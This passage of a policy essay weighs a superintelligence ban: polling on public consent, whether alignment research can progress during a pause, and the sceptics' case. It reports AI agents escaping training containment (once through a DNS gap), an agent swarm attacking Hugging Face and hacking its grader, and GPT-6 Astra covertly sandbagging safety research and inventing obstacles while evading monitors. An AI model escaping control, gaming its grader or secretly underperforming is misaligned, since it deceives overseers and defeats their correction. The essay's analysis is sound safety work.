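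If the problem is largely political, extra time may help less than the essay suggests. Researchers can make steady progress on a technical question, but rivals can repeat the same demands for decades, as members of the International Whaling Commission did. A pause would help most if governments used it to negotiate who would command the first system.

Solved alignment is therefore not enough to make lifting a ban safe. But if governments waited for every moral question to be answered, the ban would probably never end, since philosophers have disagreed about morality for more than two thousand years. A more realistic condition would be that no small group can take control of the system and that people can correct their mistakes later. The essay does not claim with confidence that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort, only that nothing else looks clearly better.

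### Would the public agree?

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires strong public support, which people could withhold even if a superintelligence were aligned and well governed.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is especially useful because it separates "never" from "not yet". The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters promised enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

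Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports a poll in which 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and a further 16 per cent fell between these positions. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

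Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the first two groups into a headline figure of 64 per cent. The two groups agree about what to do today but disagree about whether a ban should ever end.

No 2026 poll drew the same distinction as clearly. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of questions about a temporary ban. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar bill, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) described a Bryson Gillette survey. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarised a British YouGov poll, the only one in the table from outside the United States.

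| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2025 (Slashdot) | 2,344 British adults | Banning "smarter-than-human" models | 60% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Same poll | Same voters | A ban on more powerful AI "for the time being", until research proves it safe, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
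| Same poll | Same voters | The same ban, or compulsory safety measures | Ban 21%, safety measures 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
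| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of powerful AI | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |

In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative was compulsory safety measures instead of no rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were mostly rejecting an absence of rules, not asking for prohibition. However, the compulsory measures included preventing AI from evading human control. If nobody yet knows how to do that for superhuman AI, a law that really required it would in effect ban superhuman AI until researchers found out how.

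The Data for Progress result is harder to use because respondents had to accept or reject a temporary pause and a permanent ban together. Some of the 68 per cent may have wanted only the pause.

Very few Americans want faster AI development. In February 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly and 63 per cent thought it was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported similar results from an Associated Press poll published in October, with 8 per cent answering too slowly and 64 per cent too quickly. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would accept a superintelligence that scientists had found to be safe.

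### Who could say that the public had agreed?

When the Future of Life Institute announced its campaign, it cited a new poll as showing that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. A poll can reasonably support a campaign, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to end a treaty, because whoever chose the alternatives in the question could strongly influence the result, as the AI Policy Institute's polling shows.

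A legislative vote or a referendum would be clearer, since people would know the exact proposal and its consequences. But legislatures do not always follow public opinion, as the poor prospects of the Sanders and Casar bill show. And a referendum in China would be weak evidence of what Chinese people wanted.

Häggström's standard, a solid majority of the world's population, also raises the question of whether to count people worldwide or country by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. A worldwide majority might therefore approve a system that most Europeans rejected. If every country had a veto, a single country could block approval, just as a single expert could if experts had to be unanimous.

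Many people would rather leave the decision to experts. Respondents to the 2025 survey preferred that international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, in that order, decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth. Public agreement to lift the restraint would probably depend on who had checked the system. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company's own assurance would persuade few of them.

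No method of counting votes would include future generations, animals or AI systems that might be able to suffer. Public consent can make a launch more legitimate, but the launch could still wrong those who had no vote.

### Would a public veto make the ban permanent?

Solved alignment might not be enough to lift the restraint, judging by the 2025 American figures. If scientists confirmed that a superhuman system was safe, and the 34 per cent who had made that their condition all believed them, support would reach 50 per cent, including the 16 per cent who already accepted development. If the group in between also agreed, support would reach 66 per cent. That is a simple majority, but less than the three-quarters that the International Whaling Commission needs to set new catch limits. Support could reach three-quarters only if some of the people who said "never" changed their minds.

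People who answered "never" might change their minds if alignment were solved. In the same survey, 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and some of them may have answered "never" because they did not expect anyone to make it safe. But opinion could also harden. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* recorded a 12-percentage-point rise in opposition to local data centres, to 61 per cent, within months, while broader views of AI stayed stable. One serious accident could turn people against superhuman AI much faster than years of research could reassure them. A long ban might also harden opinion, though more slowly, as people got used to it.

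Drafters could reduce this danger by setting the required majority in advance and holding votes at set intervals on a specific system, with named people in charge of it. They would still have to decide how large the majority should be. The possibility that a launch is irreversible is a good reason to require more than 51 per cent, but every increase beyond that gives more power to the minority who would never agree.

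## Can alignment be worked out while development is stopped?

A ban that lasts until researchers solve alignment works only if they can make progress during it. Yet much of what they know about misaligned AI comes from studying new models, which the ban would stop companies from building. If the research stalled, nobody could produce the evidence that governments and voters were waiting for.

### Would the research stall?

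The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023, a few months after the open letter that asked for a six-month halt. Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback, because researchers have to try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. During a pause they could experiment only on models no more capable than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well, so they would have little left to learn.

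Belrose's main evidence came from the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, most of which Belrose considered useless or misleading in hindsight. More successful methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, came from companies building large models. Those methods also made the models more useful, so Belrose doubted that governments could stop work on capabilities without harming alignment research.

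Belrose also worried that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause ended. If chips kept improving at their usual rate, the same money would buy about 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. Such a leap would leave researchers little time to study one level of capability before developers reached the next.

The argument that models are too weak to teach researchers much is out of date. Amodei agrees that this was true of the models of 2023, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If development stopped at the models of 2026, researchers would still have systems that cheat, recognise tests and break out of their test environments, and it could take years to understand why they do these things.

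Events have also weakened one of Belrose's reasons for optimism. Developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do to a human brain, so Belrose expected training to remove almost any secret plan to cause harm. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its training environment even though the training already penalised such escapes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This shows that penalising bad behaviour doesn't always prevent it, though a single escape doesn't show that training can't remove bad goals.

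The objection is stronger against a very long pause. Researchers would probably learn less each year from a fixed set of models, and nobody knows how much of what they learned would apply to a far more capable system.

### The case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence has a similar pattern. In Phase 1, nobody has a system capable enough to launch. Researchers study weaker systems and look for methods that might still work on later ones, so safety progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when developers have a system capable enough to launch but delay launching it.

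Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can shape and test the real system and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He divides Phase 2 into four stages. Safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, then remains fast for about a year. As the easier problems run out, it returns to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years. After that it becomes very slow and depends on fundamental research or new kinds of AI.

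The figures below are invented, but they follow Bostrom's four stages and illustrate why this favours a short pause. Suppose the system would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developers launched it the day they finished it.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Danger at the start | Danger at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, very rapid progress | 3 months | 40% | 28% | 48 percentage points |
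| 2b, fast progress | 1 year | 28% | 17% | 11 points |
| 2c, moderate progress | 5 years | 17% | 10% | 1.4 points |
| 2d, very slow progress | 20 years | 10% | 8% | 0.1 points |

The first 15 months of the pause remove more danger than the next 25 years do. With Bostrom's figure for deaths during the wait, the best time to launch is at the end of those 15 months. With Carlsmith's lower figure, it is after about six years, and for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation, it is after about 15 years. So even with a large windfall, the best pause is short only for people who give most weight to those now alive.

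In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. When he lets the planner choose how quickly to get through Phase 1, he finds that hurrying is often worthwhile, because safety work goes faster once the system exists. In one case where Phase 1 would normally take five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years after Phase 1 begins.

The world may become more dangerous during a pause, which is a further reason to keep it short. Systems close to general intelligence could help people make biological weapons or raise the risk of war. They might also find new medicines, but Bostrom points out that clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years, so any sudden change in death rates would probably be an increase.

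Nobody has measured the size of this windfall, which is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers do seem to learn more from more capable models, as Amodei thinks. But these models are also better at recognising tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that they are getting harder to monitor. If a system changed its behaviour whenever researchers were watching, they could collect a great deal of data from it and still understand very little about it. The rapid progress in stages 2a and 2b might then never come.

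### Studying a system that might escape

Bostrom's late pause also requires developers to keep a very dangerous system under control while they study it. In the example above, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the system escapes, and that an escape is as bad as a failed launch. The total chance of catastrophe, from an escape or a failed launch, is then about 30 per cent after three months of study and about 29 per cent after 15 months, so the extra year of research barely reduces it. If the monthly chance of escape is 2 per cent, the extra year raises the total from 32 to 39 per cent.

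Better containment might reduce that risk as the study went on. But the developers would need good containment on the first day, when they knew least about the system. They would also have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, since a thief could run the system without their safeguards.

Competition would also make a late pause difficult. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a six-month lead would lose it by holding back a finished system for 15 months, unless its rivals waited too. A late pause therefore needs an international agreement nearly as much as an early one does, and governments would have to negotiate it when superhuman AI was closest.

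Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They think many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that an early pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Under their plan, diplomats would use the first part of the pause as much as alignment researchers would.

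An early pause leaves researchers with less informative systems, but those systems are easier to hold safely, and anyone who breaks the pause starts further from superhuman AI. The AI systems of 2026 already give researchers plenty to study, so the case for building a much more dangerous one before stopping is weaker than Bostrom's model implies.

### Ways to waste a pause

The calculations above assume that somebody could simply choose the length of a pause. Bostrom does not think this is realistic, and he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

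A pause could go wrong in several ways that would leave little useful time for alignment. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork while doing nothing about the real dangers. Development might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. AI companies might react to the campaign for a pause by uniting against it, playing down the risks and cutting the funding and influence of the people who study those risks.

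A badly timed campaign could also make a later one less likely to succeed. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause, do not get one, and no disaster follows, the public may stop listening to them.

Other items on the list concern politics and the economy. Calls for a pause could draw attention to AI's military value and intensify the race. Countries might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and some campaigners could turn to violence. Enforcement could push governments towards totalitarian control. People would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI for longer, without more advanced systems to help. The pause might never end, or it might end with the kind of sudden leap Belrose feared.

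Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, and they could not all happen together. For example, a pause that lasts forever cannot also end in a leap. Some of the harms depend on how the pause is designed. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chips and research into algorithms, which should make a leap much smaller, but enforcing it would also take more surveillance. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good if governments funded more safety research as an easier alternative.

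The list is most persuasive as an argument against a pause with no plan for using the time. A government that announced a halt without funding alignment research, or without giving researchers access to the best existing models, could easily reach the end of the pause with no progress on alignment.

### Who should do the research?

MIRI's leaders reportedly held in 2024 that humans should not try to align superintelligence with their current abilities. They would use a halt to produce better researchers through human enhancement, so it would matter less to them if today's research stalled. They would also see little value in Bostrom's windfall, because they doubt that today's researchers could tell a real solution from a convincing mistake.

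This view gives good reason to distrust an early claim of success, but little reason to stop the research. Better researchers would still want to know what earlier ones had tried and how real models had behaved. MIRI's own draft treaty suggests that the halt should continue until the alignment field has several years of successful work behind it, and that work would have to be done during the halt.

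Carlsmith thinks restraint should leave room for alignment research, and he expects AI systems to do much of it. They could read every result, run experiments around the clock and work in thousands of copies. If they did ten years of human research each year, they would do fifty years of it in a five-year pause. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time and all of them need chips.

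The same systems can also speed up capabilities research, which is one reason OpenAI's chief scientist thinks laboratories may have to slow down, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. A rule about how companies use their models could give alignment a head start. Lifland reports that Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety research but not to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The rule will be hard to apply to research that serves both purposes, as Belrose thought most alignment research did.

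AI systems also have to do the safety work honestly. OpenAI tested this after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company reported giving the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 per cent in the capabilities tasks. It did not say it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

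Losing three-eighths of the output would be tolerable, since a laboratory could run more copies. False results are a bigger danger. If a model gives up on a method that works and reports that the method failed, human researchers may drop it too. During a pause that relied on AI labour, this could happen across a whole field at once, and governments might conclude that alignment was harder than it was. A model could also falsely report success, though OpenAI's figures do not show Astra doing that.

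The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and doesn't seem to have been caused by a wish to escape human control. Safety researchers sometimes have to teach a model to evade monitors so that they can learn to detect evasion, and out of context that looks like helping a dangerous AI. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of these tasks. Even a well-meaning system can therefore undermine safety research if it hides its objections.

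An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, which is good news for Carlsmith's plan because it means not every AI system has the problem. Researchers could give important work to models that have passed such a comparison, or have several different models repeat the work. But the gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Until somebody does, each new model may need the same test before anyone trusts its research, and a model that recognises the test could hide the gap.

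Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". That is fair, but a pause of only a few years seems unlikely to be enough unless AI does a large share of the work. Someone who rejects AI labour altogether, as Scher and colleagues do, should expect to need decades.

### What the three halts of 2026 achieved

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, and Anthropic put off part of its work once. These halts were small and voluntary, but they are the best available evidence of what AI companies do with extra time.

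The first worry arose after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Nobody had asked them to, and according to Amodei they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The second arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

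OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, Axios reported. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes three kinds of work to strengthen its safeguards: securing the environments where models train, monitoring more of their written reasoning, and alignment research. Two weeks later, the company had determined how capable Astra was at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that it needed stronger safeguards.

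OpenAI's monitoring improved after July, when the company took nearly two weeks to notice that an agent had got out. By early September it had tools meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes and to pause a model automatically if they could not resolve the problem in that time, Fortune (2026) reported. On 20 September another agent got out while doing a search task. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

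The agent was caught quickly, but it had still escaped. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier security upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT and its other public services carried on. The company blocked the escape route in two places. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures, 北京商报 reported.

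During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases and that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company's frontier training had no live internet access, its strongest models were continually testing their own containment, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

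Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs over the summer and found three in which models had reached real outside systems, after which it paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. On 30 November, it announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights before pretraining its next model. This delay was not a response to any incident. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related projects, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

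| Halt | Cause | What stopped | What the time was for | What ends it | Was alignment the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning | Security, monitoring and alignment research | Two weeks passed | Alignment was one of three areas of work |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent's escape through DNS | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Closing the gap and preparing safer training | OpenAI resumed after tightening containment | Mainly containment, though the new run was to have more alignment measures |
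| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights and alignment | January at the earliest, once the company meets its standard | Yes, together with security |

OpenAI's halts were short because its engineers could find a particular gap and close it. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of faults to fix, and 11 days is far too little time to find out why an agent tried to get around its restrictions. Anthropic's delay comes closest to a pause that ends when an alignment standard is met, but the company set that standard itself and will decide whether it has met it.

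One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought somebody would expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic can check this better than either reader.

Even if the six-week delay is entirely real, the AI Futures Project estimates from its model that it will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Much of the progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's other research does. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both assessments can be right, because a company can give up a good part of its lead without slowing the field by much.

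The same model suggests that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would achieve more if the company kept to it as AI took over its research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Moving staff to alignment may matter more than the delays. A hundred people working on alignment for six weeks would do more than eleven person-years of work, and they could continue after pretraining resumed.

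## Does needing alignment concede the sceptics' case?

Anthropic delayed its next model partly to give alignment researchers more time, and most proposals for a longer halt have a similar aim. Sceptics of sociotechnical safety can take this as support for their view. If restraint on superhuman AI mainly gives researchers time to work on alignment, then laws and institutions look like a way of waiting for the technical work that really matters. How much advocates of restraint have to concede depends on which version of the claim the sceptics are making.

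### Two versions of the claim

In its strong form, the sceptics' case is that sociotechnical measures cannot address superhuman AI agents at all. Laws and inspections work on people because other people can catch violations. An agent much more capable than its inspectors could mislead them, so only its own goals could make it safe. In its weak form, the case is that such measures can hold off the danger for a time, but not for good without technical alignment.

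Few published authors defend the strong form outright. Rost (2026) gives it the best support in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that theories of government assume that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. For example, a legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can tell when the bank has done badly and take the power back.

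Rost imagines giving a superintelligence limited authority to govern, and checks the arrangement against six requirements, such as accountability and the ability of citizens to shut the system down. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, by limiting the scope of the system's authority and making the institution more resilient. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions and could never effectively contest its power. The checks would also start to fail together, since they all depend on people being able to understand what the system is doing.

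This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to regulate a superintelligence after somebody has built it, but it does not show that governments cannot stop people from building one. Rost regards preventing unsafe superintelligence as compatible with preparing to govern it.

An older doubt is about politics. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that strategies that need majority support take much time and effort, and he thought projects that a single well-funded group could carry out were usually more plausible. He now campaigns for an international ban, the kind of strategy he then thought less promising.

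The weak form is much more common. *Superintelligence 20*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises him as saying that limiting an AI's capabilities is a short-term measure and that people will eventually want to choose its motivations. A commenter on *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, says that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone who matters follows them. The commenter thinks all of these are very hard, and is sceptical of never building it because "forever is a very long time".

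### What sociotechnical authors reply

Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. But they did not propose abandoning technical research. Lazar helped organise a workshop in November 2023 for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported that he concluded the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

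On this view, alignment research is part of a sociotechnical approach, so needing it does not concede the sceptics' case. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) share this view in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which proposes to extend AI safety research rather than replace it. Their co-authors include Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for work on the dangers of advanced AI.

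Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reports that the investor Mike Solana objected to the wider definition, arguing that preventing human extinction is obviously different from deciding how diverse an image generator's pictures should be. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary distinctions. That seems fair, but it leaves the sceptics' question open, because a measure that works well against a biased hiring system might be useless against a superhuman agent.

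Dobbe comes closer to answering it. He argues that a reliable component is neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe system. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. Weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. If that holds for AI in general, good institutions could make an unreliable model safe.

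The weather example works because a wrong forecast doesn't stop the pilot from noticing the storm. A misaligned agent might hide its mistakes, and a superhuman one might hide them too well for people to find. Dobbe's claim that reliability is insufficient therefore applies to superhuman AI much more easily than his claim that it is unnecessary.

*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the boldest reply. It accepts that capable agents may have any goals, including deceptive ones, and may fake good behaviour during tests. It proposes external rules and penalties that leave agents worse off if they misbehave, much as a society keeps order without first making every citizen good.

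A little arithmetic shows where this could fail. Suppose an agent gains *G* if it breaks a rule undetected and loses *L* if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. Obeying the rule pays when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

To deter violations, the penalty must be worth more than a ninth of the gain if institutions catch 90 per cent of them, but more than 99 times the gain if they catch 1 per cent. A superhuman agent would be harder to catch, and if it could take over the world, it might gain almost everything it wanted and leave nobody to punish it. The proposal is promising for today's agents, but it depends on enforcers staying ahead of the agents they police, and Rost gives good reason to doubt that they could.

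### Is "solved" the wrong target?

MIRI wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", but Großmann (2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*) thinks it may never be solved.

People disagree about what AI should be aligned to, and their values change, partly because of AI. Even if they agreed on a target, nobody could check every possible case. Großmann cites a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently expressive AI system meets a non-trivial alignment requirement on all inputs, and that no finite number of tests can settle it.

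Agents that behave well individually may also behave badly as a group. In one experiment that Großmann describes, multi-agent organisations built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope but that "peers" were doing it, and recommended continuing.

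If Großmann is right, a ban that waits for a complete solution to alignment would be permanent in practice. But the impossibility results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, so they don't rule out getting good evidence about a particular system under restricted conditions. Carlsmith's scheme of approving one level of capability at a time requires only that kind of evidence.

Großmann wants people to watch how AI affects society, build resilience and keep adapting the rules, with alignment complementing these measures rather than replacing them. This suits harms that people can notice and reverse, such as AI agents flooding a public consultation with comments, but it suits a superintelligence less well, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to adapt anything. Großmann also worries that waiting for alignment will delay measures that people need now. That is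 a good objection to waiting while development continues, but during a ban, governments could build institutions while researchers worked on alignment.

### What the exit argument grants

Anyone who argues that restraint needs a safe way to end concedes the weak form of the sceptics' case. But the argument applies only if the restraint ends with somebody building superhuman AI. People would then need verified safety, which might come from something close to alignment research rather than from alignment itself.

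The argument does not support the strong form of the sceptics' case, because a ban that holds prevents superhuman agents from existing, so its enforcers have to outwit only companies and governments. The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after the ban, when institutions without technical help would have to manage agents that might outwit them.

Sociotechnical authors also find support here, because solving alignment would not be enough to make lifting a ban safe. Casper points out that nuclear engineers have practically solved their own alignment problem, since reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, yet the world still faces the danger of nuclear war. Similarly, *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) observes that an AI system can be faithful to its operator without serving the public.

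Casper goes further and denies that safety requires better alignment, because he thinks people are more likely than not already good enough at it. He expects any catastrophe to come from people who ignored the best available practices. That may be true of present systems. But OpenAI employs many alignment researchers, and its agents still escaped their restrictions twice in 2026. This makes it harder to believe that existing methods would be enough for superhuman systems.

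### How restraint and research multiply each other

A simple model makes "complement" more exact. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Let *r*₀ be the chance that superhuman AI built today would cause a catastrophe, *T* the number of years of restraint, and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the danger. When the restraint ends, the danger is

*r*₀ × e^(−*sT*)

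The table starts from a danger of 50 per cent.

| Years of restraint | No safety progress | Progress of 5% a year | Progress of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 40 | 50% | 7% | 1% |

If safety research makes no progress, the danger is as great after even forty years of restraint as it was at the start. The model leaves out the benefit of living those forty years without that danger. The speed of research makes no difference without restraint, because developers launch the system before anyone can use the results.

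Between the extremes, restraint and alignment research make each other more valuable, up to a point. Doubling the rate of alignment progress from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the danger by 9 percentage points if the restraint lasts five years and by 12 if it lasts ten. The reduction is only 6 points if the restraint lasts forty years, because research at the slower rate would already have removed most of the danger.

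The turning point comes when *sT* equals 1. An extra year of restraint changes the value of faster research in proportion to

(1 − *sT*) × e^(−*sT*)

which is positive while *sT* is below 1 and negative afterwards. By then the danger has fallen to about 37 per cent of its starting level, or from 50 to 18 per cent. Restraint and research are therefore complements while most of the danger remains, and become substitutes when either could finish the job. With no superhuman AI built and no agreed method for aligning one, the world is probably still well short of that point.

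### Insurance for a permanent ban

Supporters of a permanent ban do not intend it to end, so they may see no use for alignment research. But they should allow for the chance that the ban fails. Suppose it has a constant yearly rate of failure, *h*. The chance that it fails around year *T* is proportional to *h* × e^(−*hT*), and whoever then builds superhuman AI faces a danger of *r*₀ × e^(−*sT*). Averaging over every possible year of failure gives

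*r*₀ × *h* / (*h* + *s*)

If the danger starts at 50 per cent and nobody does alignment research, the expected danger remains 50 per cent however late the ban fails. If research reduces the danger by 10 per cent a year and the ban has a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, the expected danger is 50 × 5/15, or about 17 per cent.

The benefit is smaller for someone who expects the ban to be very stable and looks only a century ahead. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years is about 5 per cent without research and 0.5 per cent with it. That is still a large gain for the cost of a research field. The research would be worthless only to someone certain that the ban would hold.

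This assumes that alignment research leaves the ban as strong as it was. Critics have two reasons to doubt that.

### When alignment research could backfire

Alignment work might speed up capabilities because, as Belrose argued, the two are hard to separate. Casper says that progress on alignment at the frontier brings powerful AI closer and makes misuse more dangerous. In a race, alignment work is worthwhile if it increases the speed of safety research (*s*) multiplied by the time left (*T*). Doubling *s* therefore helps if it cuts *T* by less than half.

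Under a ban, the worry is that published alignment results would help somebody who was breaking it. Suppose that alignment research doubled the ban's failure rate, from 5 to 10 per cent a year:

| | Danger when the ban fails, on average | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment research, 5% failure rate | 50% | 32% |
| Research cuts the danger by 10% a year, 10% failure rate | 25% | 25% |
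| Research cuts the danger by 2% a year, 10% failure rate | 42% | 38% |

Alignment research would be worth this drawback if it progressed quickly, but slow research would make the next 20 years more dangerous, even though it would still lower the danger at the moment of failure. The objection is therefore strongest for people who, like MIRI's leaders, think alignment research is making almost no progress.

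Doubling the failure rate is a deliberately harsh assumption. Governments could keep the riskiest work in monitored facilities and delay publishing anything that would help a secret project. They could also favour research that reveals little about how to build stronger models, such as better tests, although identifying it would be difficult. MIRI expects, for example, that studying the internal workings of existing models, which looks like pure safety research, could eventually reveal much cheaper ways to build new ones.

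Alignment research could also weaken a ban without speeding up capabilities. As Carlsmith points out, if AI systems are to do much of the research, the rules have to allow them enough chips and give researchers access to sufficiently capable models. A government could use any such exemption to hide forbidden work.

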